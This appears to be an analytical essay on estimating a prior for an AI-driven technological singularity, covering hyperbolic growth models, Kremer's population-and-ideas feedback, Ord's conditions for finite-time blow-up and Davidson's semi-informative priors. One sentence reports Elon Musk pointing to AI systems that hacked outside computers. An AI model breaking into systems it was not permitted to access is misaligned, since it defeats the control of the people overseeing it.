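# Setting a Prior for a Technological Singularity and Testing the Hypothesis

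## What the singularity hypothesis claims and why it needs a prior

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by ever faster technological change. In many versions, the change comes from artificial intelligence (AI) that helps to build better AI. Most proposed dates for a singularity rest on judgement, but the phase-transition conjecture is an attempt to estimate one from data. Near certain phase transitions, such as the one at which cooling iron becomes magnetic, several physical quantities rise towards infinity along a known curve. Human knowledge, the level of technology or the interdependence of people far apart might follow the same kind of curve as a singularity approaches. If they do, a forecaster could fit the curve to past data and find the date at which it becomes infinite.

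### The analogy and its weak point

As iron cools towards its critical temperature T_c, about 770 °C, its response to a weak magnetic field grows roughly in proportion to 1/(T − T_c)^γ, where γ is a fixed number. The correlation length, the distance over which one part of the metal noticeably affects another, grows in the same way, until almost every part depends on every other. Neither quantity becomes infinite, because a piece of iron has a finite size and the curve rounds off near its peak. Physicists believe that exponents such as γ depend on a few general features of a system, such as its number of dimensions, and hardly at all on its chemistry. Much of the conjecture's appeal comes from this, because a law that doesn't depend on the details of atoms might not depend on the details of societies either.

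Putting time in place of temperature gives the formula

x = A/(t_c − t)^q

where x is the growing quantity, A sets the scale, t_c is the critical time (the date at which the formula gives infinity) and q is the critical exponent, which sets how steeply x climbs. This is a power-law divergence.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted power laws to population, economic output and stock indices and estimated a critical time of 2052, give or take ten years. They saw the singularity as an idealisation that foreshadows an abrupt change of regime, as at a phase transition, and did not expect population to become infinite. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the infinity the same way. The growth rate of world population had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before their critical time, and Johansen and Sornette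 attributed this largely to the rounding-off that finite size produces. But unless someone specifies beforehand how wide the rounding may be, a slowdown supports the theory about as well as continued acceleration would.

The analogy is weakest where it substitutes time for temperature. The power law describes iron that has settled at a fixed temperature. An experimenter can hold iron at that temperature until it settles, but no one can hold the world at a fixed date. Time also wouldn't cause the change itself. Some other variable, perhaps computing power or the number of researchers, would have to drive it, and that variable would have to approach its threshold at a steady pace for time to work as a substitute.

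Even changing the parameter at a steady pace does not restore the laboratory result. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes sharply, and *Universality and Hysteresis in Slow Sweeping of Bifurcations* (2023) shows that behaviour near one is different in kind when the parameter is moving than when it is fixed. In *Testing Critical Slowing Down as a Bifurcation Indicator* (2020), experimenters steadily swept a parameter of a two-variable system through a bifurcation. The usual warning sign, slow recovery from a disturbance, appeared only after the system had passed the bifurcation. These are small physical systems, so they prove little about civilisations, but they weaken the case for inferring a timetable from an equilibrium curve.

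Many phase transitions also lack this kind of divergence. Water, for example, freezes abruptly, and very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a first crystal forms. If a decisive AI system arrives the way that first crystal forms, its date could depend on an accident that can't be predicted from earlier trends.

There is, however, a route to the same formula that needs no phase transition. Suppose that a quantity's growth depends on its own size:

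dx/dt = kx^r

Here k is a constant and r is the feedback exponent. When r is above 1, the solution is the power-law divergence above, with q = 1/(r − 1), and the time from a starting level x₀ to the divergence is x₀^(1 − r)/((r − 1)k). For r = 2, doubling the starting level halves that time. So the critical time depends on the starting level, unlike T_c, which is a property of iron. Because this equation describes change over time, feedback is a much better reason than the analogy to look for a divergence. The equation does not establish whether the feedback between people and ideas is strong enough to put r above 1.

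### Kinds of growth

Exponential growth is the case r = 1. The quantity grows by the same percentage each year and stays finite at every date. Power-law divergence is also called hyperbolic growth. In its simplest form, with q = 1, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. The table compares two curves that start at 1, an exponential that doubles every 50 years and a hyperbola whose critical time is year 100.

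| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4% |
| 90 | 3.48 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.94 | 100 | 100% |

The hyperbola doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within a century. For the first 50 years, though, it stays below the other curve but within about 6% of it, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a noisy record that stopped at year 50.

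Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is super-exponential because the percentage rate keeps rising, but if the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. The paper also gives the example of dx/dt = x log x, whose solution is a double exponential and is likewise always finite. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence for a finite-time singularity in particular.

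The phrase "power law" causes trouble of its own, because it has three common uses:

- A power law in the time remaining, A/(t_c − t)^q, goes to infinity at t_c.
- A power law in elapsed time, such as t², never does, and its percentage growth rate falls as the years pass. It arises when r lies between 0 and 1; r = ½, for instance, gives growth as t².
- A power-law distribution describes how common different sizes are, as when the share of cities with more than x inhabitants falls in proportion to 1/x^α for some constant α. It contains no clock at all.

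All three give a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so telling them apart requires knowing what the horizontal axis shows. For a power-law divergence, it must show the time remaining until t_c, which requires choosing a value for t_c before drawing the graph.

### The parts and versions of the hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides any singularity hypothesis into three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. This division comes from Eden, Steinhart and colleagues' 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. Thorstad argues against the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

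The growth component requires more than exponential growth, which adds more each year than the last but at a constant percentage rate. Thorstad points out that even intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hyperbolic model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The hypothesis also claims a break in history, which no growth curve can establish alone.

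Writers disagree on the components. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term. One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. Another is a shift to new forms of organisation, loosely called a phase transition, in which no quantity grows to infinity. A third is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow. Because these meanings differ so much, a single probability for "the singularity" is close to useless.

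Four claims in particular need separate treatment, because people often slide from one to the next.

**Past growth was hyperbolic.** The truth of this historical claim depends on the data series. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) reports hyperbolic fits for world population and world output, but exponential growth in the number of US patents since about 1860. Hyperbolic growth may also have ended, as it did for population around 1970.

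**Some quantity is growing hyperbolically now.** The quantity could be something other than machine ability. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek essay of February 2026, fitted hyperbolas to five series connected with AI, including test scores and the amount of text a dollar buys from a model. The only series that curved towards a finite date was the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, which measures researchers' excitement rather than machine ability.

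Bellina and colleagues doubt that the fitted singularity date, t_c, is meaningful. By their account, Charlemagne, with population data up to the year 800, would have expected a singularity in 300 years, and Napoleon would have expected one in 30. A calculation made in 1960 gave 2026. They add that real populations grow in discrete steps, and that the discrete versions of their models never reach infinity at a finite date, so t_c may be an artefact of treating growth as continuous. Ord makes the milder claim that a hyperbola can be a good model over a huge range of values and still fail before t_c. The significance of a singularity also depends on what is being measured. Ord notes that a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, which is an achievement but not necessarily a break in history.

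**AI will improve itself explosively.** This is a claim about a mechanism. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This process might be explosive in practice without being hyperbolic. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, no singularity can occur, however large the gains per round. Yet AI that only made research ten times faster would still produce a decade's worth of progress each year. Growth can also be hyperbolic without AI, as world population growth was for centuries.

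Public debate in 2026 mixed these meanings. In July, Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compared the statements of several technology leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", although a 2025 essay of his had described only a "larval version" of AI that improves itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills". Elon Musk had declared that the singularity was here, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. Those events are striking, but they don't measure growth over time. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Fitting a hyperbola to growth data would not confirm or refute most of these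 remarks.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Suppose that someone does find a series that a hyperbola fits well. How far that should raise confidence in the hypothesis depends partly on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. That earlier probability is the prior. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a good fit would turn up 80% of the time under the hypothesis and 8% of the time without it, the ratio is 10. The updated probability is the posterior, and the rule for finding it is simplest in odds: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so

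(1/19) × 10 = 10/19, a posterior of 10/29, or about 34%.

With a prior of one in a thousand, the same fit gives a posterior of about 1%. Two people can therefore agree on the data and on the quality of the fit, and still reach posteriors that differ by a factor of more than thirty. Much of the dispute between advocates of the hypothesis and sceptics such as Thorstad, who starts from a low prior, has this form.

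That example also assumes a generous likelihood ratio. In the first half of the table above, the exponential and the hyperbola nearly coincide, so noisy data from those years would be almost equally probable under either. The ratio would be close to 1, and the posterior would barely differ from the prior.

The prior must also be set on a definite claim. Anyone who dates an AI-driven break in history from a fitted curve is claiming that a relevant quantity is now growing hyperbolically, that the curve's critical time marks a real event, and that AI is the cause. The probability that all three claims are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one. Someone might reasonably give even odds to hyperbolic growth in the historical record and well under 1% to a particular date for the break.

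## How feedback between people and ideas can produce a singularity

A prior for hyperbolic growth needs some reason to expect growth of that kind, and the usual reason is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and better ideas allow more people to live. The case for giving the phase-transition conjecture a substantial prior rests on a model of this loop with two quantities, the population N and the level of science S:

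dN/dt = C₁NS

dS/dt = C₂SN

C₁ and C₂ are constants. If science stayed constant, population would grow exponentially under the first equation. But the percentage growth rate of science rises with the number of people, and the percentage growth rate of population rises with science, so each keeps speeding up the other's growth.

### Solving the model

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dN/dS = C₁/C₂. Each gain in science therefore comes with a fixed gain in population, and the difference C₂N − C₁S never changes. In the simplest case the difference is zero, so C₁S = C₂N and the first equation becomes

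dN/dt = C₂N²

It is easiest to follow 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −(dN/dt)/N², which equals −C₂. So 1/N falls in a straight line from its starting value, 1/N₀, and reaches zero at t_c = 1/(C₂N₀). Turning the fraction back over gives

N = 1/(C₂(t_c − t)) and S = 1/(C₁(t_c − t))

Both quantities diverge with q = 1. The percentage growth rate of each is 1/(t_c − t), so growth of 1% a year means 100 years remain until t_c, and 2% means 50.

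If the difference isn't zero, science and population start with different growth rates, and the gap between them stays fixed. A singularity still follows from any positive starting values. If science initially grows at 2% a year and population at 0.5%, it arrives after about 92 years. But the curves are close to hyperbolas only near the end. Long before t_c, if science grows faster, population is nearly constant and science grows nearly exponentially, so early data might not show a power law even if the world obeyed these equations exactly.

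The verbal argument for the model also fits a slightly different second equation. If scientific progress is simply proportional to the number of researchers, and researchers are a fixed share of the population, then

dS/dt = C₂N

Here people add science at a rate that doesn't depend on how much science already exists. Dividing the equations now gives dN/dS = (C₁/C₂)S, so N = (C₁/2C₂)S², leaving out a constant that matters little near the end. Substituting this into the second equation gives dS/dt = (C₁/2)S², and the solution is

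S = 2/(C₁(t_c − t)) and N = 2/(C₁C₂(t_c − t)²)

The model still produces a singularity, and science still diverges with q = 1, but population now diverges with q = 2. The growth rate of population is therefore 2/(t_c − t), so growth of 2% a year means that 100 years remain until the singularity instead of 50.

Both versions are cases of the feedback equation dx/dt = kx^r. When r is above 1, x^(1 − r) falls linearly to zero, as 1/N did, so q = 1/(r − 1). The growth rate is q/(t_c − t). For population, r is 2 in the first version and 3/2 in the second. The remaining time is q divided by the current growth rate, so it depends heavily on r. At a growth rate of 2% a year, the remaining time is 50 years if r is 2, 500 years if r is 1.1 and 5,000 years if r is 1.01.

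A forecaster who believes in the loop but doesn't know r therefore knows very little about the date. For AI that improves itself, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average waiting time is infinite if the forecaster's uncertainty about the exponent extends right down to the threshold. This is true even when a singularity is certain to happen eventually, though there is still a median date.

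Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random moments instead of smoothly. The threshold for a singularity stays the same, but the model now gives a range of possible dates instead of one. The standard deviation of the time left is a fixed fraction of its average, however close the singularity is. With r = 2, their formulas give a fraction of about 58% if each improvement doubles capability and about 22% if each raises it by 10%. This uncertainty remains even for someone who knows every constant in the model.

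### Kremer's theory of population and technology

The two equations don't explain why science should raise the growth rate of population. Kremer (1993) gave an economic reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, based on two assumptions. The first is that ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use an invention once someone has made it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

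Suppose output is S·N^(2/3), where S is now technology. Output grows less than proportionally with the number of workers because land is fixed. Income per head is then S/N^(1/3), and keeping it constant requires N to grow as S³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. If the growth rate of technology is gN, where g measures each person's inventiveness, the growth rate of population is 3gN. This again gives dN/dt proportional to N², with q = 1.

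Kremer also considers inventions that add a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N^(2/3), so r = 5/3 and q = 3/2. The table lists the four combinations.

| Effect of science on population | Effect of population on science | r for population | q for population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its growth rate | Sets its growth rate | 2 | 1 |
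| Sets its growth rate | Sets the amount added each year | 3/2 | 2 |
| Sets its size | Sets its growth rate | 2 | 1 |
| Sets its size | Sets the amount added each year | 5/3 | 3/2 |

All four lead to a singularity, which counts in favour of the mechanism because the result doesn't depend on one exact equation. The exponent does depend on the equation, and because the theory allows q to be anything from 1 to 2, a forecaster can't use it to choose beforehand which curve to fit.

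The loop also requires population to respond strongly to better technology. Kremer considers whether technology could have accelerated by itself, without a growing number of inventors. To match the population record, technology's growth rate would have had to rise roughly with the cube of its level, so the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have raised the growth rate about eightfold. The growth rate did not rise nearly that much. Existing ideas alone have not sped up the growth of new ones enough to produce a singularity, and over most of history the rest of the feedback came from population growth.

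Some evidence that more people produce more ideas doesn't depend on fitting a curve. When the seas rose around the end of the last ice age, they cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. A larger region could hold more people, so it should have made faster progress. By 1500 the order of technological development matched the order of land area, and on Flinders Island the population had died out. Kremer puts the odds of such a match arising by chance at 1 in 120. The match is suggestive, but it covers only five cases, and the regions differed in their land as well as their size. The model also fits population densities less well than it fits the ranking. When set to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while the estimate from historical sources is 0.36.

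### Why population left the curve

The model's prediction for population failed after about 1960. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the old trend to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 4.5 billion in 1980. If its growth rate had stayed proportional to its size, the rate would have climbed from 2.0% a year to almost 3%. In the figures that Kremer uses, it fell to 1.8%.

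Population growth slowed because people started having fewer children, a change that demographers call the demographic transition, and not because of famine or biological limits. Kremer explains it with the same loop that produced the acceleration. Population can grow only so fast, whereas the growth rate of technology kept rising with the number of inventors. Technology eventually grew faster than population, and income per head rose instead of falling back. More income helps more children survive when people are poor, but at high incomes parents' time is worth more and education costs more, so families become smaller.

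In this extended model, if ideas get harder to find, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to population's. The theory that explains past hyperbolic growth therefore predicts that technological growth will fade towards zero if population stops growing and nothing substitutes for the people that growth would have added.

### The proposed repair

One reply to this failure keeps both equations but changes N from population to "science-producing power", the combined research capacity of people and computers. For most of history people supplied all of this power, so population followed the hyperbola. After computers arrived, population no longer measured all of it, and science-producing power may have kept following the hyperbola while nobody was measuring it.

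An earlier repair also replaced population with another quantity. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen starts from a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which technology sets the largest population the world can support and population drives technology. The two grow hyperbolically together, and the model fitted world population closely until 1962. Heylighen suggests that the growth then moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and ability to innovate. Replacing population with either human potential or science-producing power preserves the equations despite their poor fit to population after 1962, so that poor fit can't show which replacement, if any, is correct.

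The first argument for science-producing power is simplicity. Countless non-linear terms could be used in the population equation to account for falling birth rates, and some of them remove the singularity. Keeping the equations unchanged avoids choosing among these terms, but it requires deciding how many people a computer counts as. That number is unknown and must have changed enormously since the 1950s. If it can take any value in any year, the combined total of people and computers can follow almost any rising curve. Adding a term is also less arbitrary than this argument suggests. Kremer adds a single relation, between income and population growth, and supports it with separate evidence on how many children people have.

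The first equation also loses its original justification, which was that better technology fed more people, who then had children. Computers multiply only when someone pays for them, so their growth needs another explanation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers one based on two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. This gives the repair an economic basis, but the result now depends on the strength of the loops, which the original equations cannot determine.

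The second argument compares the repair with the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to a Sun-centred one. Ptolemy used circles upon circles to describe the planets' complicated paths as seen from Earth, but the paths are simple ellipses when seen from the Sun. Perhaps population is a similarly poor viewpoint and research power a good one. The comparison makes the repair worth trying, but it leaves out why the astronomical change succeeded. Copernicus still needed extra circles after he put the Sun at the centre. Kepler found the ellipses later by testing curves against precise observations of Mars. Everyone agreed on those observations, and changing the viewpoint involved no adjustable exchange rate.

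A closer comparison might be with attempts to save Newton's law of gravity by proposing unseen planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers calculated where another planet would have to be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Both proposals kept a simple law and added a hidden quantity, but only Neptune was confirmed by independent observation. Science-producing power has not yet been confirmed in this way.

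The third argument, which is about timing, should hardly move the odds. Population left its hyperbolic curve within a few decades of the first electronic computers, and some people expect a singularity in science not long afterwards. The argument is that these dates look too close together to be chance, given thousands of years of hyperbolic growth. This is partly circular, because the date of a future singularity is exactly what is in question. Hyperbolic growth also crowds events together towards its end. On a hyperbola that diverges in 2027, the doubling that begins in the year 27 takes 1,000 years, and the one that begins in 1960 takes about 33, so two developments separated by the same amount of progress would be much closer together in the twentieth century than in antiquity. Rising technology also helps to explain both the computers and the smaller families. The coincidence is therefore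 nearly as likely without the repair as with it.

A rough calculation shows how much research computers would have had to do. A hyperbola that passes through 3.0 billion people in 1960 and diverges in 2027 implies research power equal to about 29 billion people by 2020. The actual population was 7.8 billion, so computers would have had to supply nearly three quarters of the total. That share seems far too high for machines that were useful to scientists but did almost no research unaided. A later critical time would shrink the gap, but the curve would then fit the earlier population data less well.

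The repair may make more sense as a claim about the future. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes AI at level A and human engineers at a fixed level I. While people do the engineering, dA/dt = kIA and growth is exponential. When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering, so A replaces I in the equation and dA/dt = kA². To illustrate, Kendiukhov measures A by computer speed, assumes it doubles every 18 months, and puts human engineers a hundred times above current machines. AI then takes ten years to catch up and about two more to reach the singularity.

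If this version is right, there is less reason to expect past data to reveal a coming singularity. Kendiukhov points out that growth before the handover looks the same whatever law governs it afterwards, so an exponential trend is compatible with a later singularity or with none. A gradual handover might bend the curve upwards in advance, but until the curve bends, fitting a power law to the data would show no sign of a singularity.

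Adding up the power of people and machines also assumes that extra workers can always speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that they can't. However many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because some steps depend on the results of others. There is a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once, and better tools raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, only later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured how quickly the ceiling rises, so for now this is a reason to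 be more uncertain about r, not to put it below 1.

### When feedback leads to a singularity

All of these models use powers of x, which makes r = 1 the threshold for both sustained acceleration and divergence in finite time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that improves its own software and finds that returns above 1 are necessary and sufficient for both. Growth in such a model can't keep accelerating without diverging in finite time.

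Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power law. Let the growth equation be dx/dt = f(x), where f is any positive function. Climbing a small distance dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb from x₀ to infinity is

t_c − t₀ = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to ∞

where t₀ is the starting date. A singularity occurs exactly when this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

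Growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity if its doubling times don't shrink fast enough. When dx/dt = x², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, all the doublings together take only twice as long as the first. When dx/dt = x log x, the doubling times are roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. They also shrink toward zero, but their sum is infinite, so x stays finite at every date. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the sum finite and restores the singularity.

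Ord describes how the equation x log x could arise if x is the number of AI researchers. Each researcher would contribute in proportion to the logarithm of x, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord accepts that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily make growth follow a different equation. The case would matter little if smooth equations fully described growth.

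Whether a singularity occurs also depends on how long feedback takes. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help with the next one. If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so x is still finite, however large the gains. The rule f(x) = x² gives a hyperbola when growth is continuous, but only a double exponential when each round takes the same time. Li and colleagues similarly find that any fixed delay prevents the singularity in a continuous model where progress depends on the level of AI some fixed time earlier.

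To reach one, the rounds themselves must get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time, and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that x eventually passes every level.

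Both conditions are necessary. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets them. If AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years, they then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After four years they have finished infinitely many doublings.

Two of Ord's examples show that a process without a singularity can be far more dramatic to live through than one with a singularity. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies x by 2^x. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to x. Starting from x = 1, both processes finish four rounds in a little over two years, by which time x has passed 10^600 in the first and reached about 3 in the second. Only the second has a singularity, after about a hundred years, because its rounds shorten just fast enough for their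 total length to be finite.

The theorem also applies to people. Human generations last decades, so population could never have met the Zeno condition, even if families had stayed large. A smooth hyperbola described population well when the population grew by only about 1% per generation. At 2% a year, it grows by more than 60% in 25 years, so treating growth as continuous is no longer safe. Computers have much shorter feedback loops, and in that respect replacing people with research power brings a singularity closer, but it still doesn't bring generation times to zero. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving the initial training of an AI model can take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

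If generation times reach a minimum, growth that had looked hyperbolic will become slower than hyperbolic. Ord finds it especially plausible that growth will start out exponential at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens each round, become exponential again at a machine pace, and then level off as it nears some final limit. While growth is speeding up, a hyperbola could fit well and might even predict the next few years, but the acceleration would have to stop before the hyperbola's critical time.

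None of this establishes whether r is above 1 today, and measuring r would not settle whether a singularity will occur. Suppose careful experiments found r = 1.5 while AI improved a thousandfold. If r then fell to 1, growth would become exponential and no singularity would follow. If the experiments had found r = 0.8, a later rise to 1.5 could still produce one. In both cases, AI would cross any finite range of improvement in finite time, so whether growth blows up depends entirely on how r behaves beyond the measured range. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, unless there is a strong reason to trust a particular equation. He still counts a measured r above 1 as evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as evidence against.

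That seems right, but it weakens forecasts less than it first appears to. Most people who worry about explosive growth care about the next thousandfold improvement, not about infinity. A measurement of r over a similar range is useful for forecasting that improvement, but much less so when r is close to 1, where a small error can make fading growth look like accelerating growth.

### How much a mechanism can add to the prior

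A hyperbola in a data series deserves little credence without a mechanism, because it is one of many curves that someone might find by chance. For example, nothing suggests that papers about "emergent" AI behaviour cause more such papers at an ever-increasing rate, so a hyperbola in their count is weak evidence. There is a far stronger case for the loop between people and ideas, which has a clear economic logic, leads to a singularity under several different equations, and is broadly consistent with thousands of years of population growth.

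Applying that support to AI takes three more steps. Machines have to replace people across almost all of research. The feedback exponent then has to be above 1, after allowing for harder problems and for limits on working in parallel. Finally, generation times have to keep falling long enough for growth to roughly follow a hyperbola over a wide range. Suppose these steps have probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all three is then 15%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a measurable quantity already shows the curve, the prior for finding it in present data is 3%.

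These inputs are guesses, and modest changes to each could move the result several-fold in either direction. But the structure of the calculation matters more than the exact answer. Someone could reasonably hold a prior of 10% or 20% for a future period of hyperbolic growth based on a mechanism alone. It is much harder to defend a prior above a few percent that today's data already reveal its date, because in the most convincing version of the repair, hyperbolic growth begins only when machines take over research. The limits on generation time leave almost no probability for a literal infinity in AI capability.

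## Ways to derive a prior from similar cases and from ignorance

The argument from mechanism ended in a chain of guessed probabilities. *Singularity and phase transition 2* (Valentin2026), the forum post that proposed science-producing power, argues that the prior is high enough to make a check worthwhile but gives no number. To get one, a forecaster can look at how long similar projects took, spread probability over possible values of the feedback exponent, or consult other forecasters. Each method requires several choices that the evidence doesn't settle, and those choices usually affect the resulting prior more than the arithmetic does.

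### Counting failed years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had seen one sunrise and one failure before starting to count. This result, called Laplace's rule of succession, also implies that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

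In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

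Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The rule's result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If each trial lasts two years, the ten-year chance drops to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

The repair is to change the imaginary record that the observer starts with. Instead of one success in two tries, suppose one success in 1/p tries, where p is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first year. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

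1/(n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case p = 1/2. With p = 1/300 and the 70 failed years up to the end of 2026, the chance for next year is 1/370. To get the chance over ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each one:

(369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379) = 369/379

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

When p is small, the failures barely change the estimate. Seventy failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas someone who started with Laplace's 1/2 would now be at 1/72. Even counting each failure twice, as a less confident forecaster might, lowers Davidson's estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6% when p is 1/300. Anyone who gets a very low probability from this method must therefore have started with one, by expecting in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

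### How the reference class moves the answer

A value for p has to come from a reference class, a set of cases that resemble AGI in some relevant way. Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for the ten years from the end of 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field sets out to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
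| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same class, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative class. The evidence for this class is a list of 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, and the conservative estimate is meant to allow for this.

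The limit based on technologies under development in 2020 is a consistency check. If scientific fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high p, the method predicts a transformation every few years, but Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 successes per decade from all ten together.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but the least obvious connection to AGI. The rate at which they were resolved also predates AI's contributions to mathematics. In September 2026, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that a smooth external force can drive the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to a singularity. The Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as apparently settled, though it had not yet completed its own evaluation. A base rate from human mathematicians will now be too low for conjectures, whatever it implies about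 AGI.

AGI belongs to all of these classes, and the formula doesn't determine which one is right. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Robin Hanson's growth modes and David Roodman's growth model add another class, the economy's past.

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to choose how to weight the years. The limit of 1/130 is based on only two transformative events and assumes that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. If the two events are the arrival of farming and of industry, giving equal weight to each of the roughly 12,000 years since farming began yields 1/6,000 instead, and the ten-year chance falls from 4.8% to under 0.2%. Weighting by technological progress seems much better, since very little research happened in a Bronze Age year. But if the amount of research matters, it's hard to see why every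 year since 1956 should count equally.

Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total AI research, or in the computing used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so unusually many trials would fit into the years before 2036. The central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing.

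Rather than choose one class, a forecaster can average over several, in three steps:

1. Give each candidate value of p a weight.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that its p gave to the 70 failures, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Average the ten-year probabilities using the new weights.

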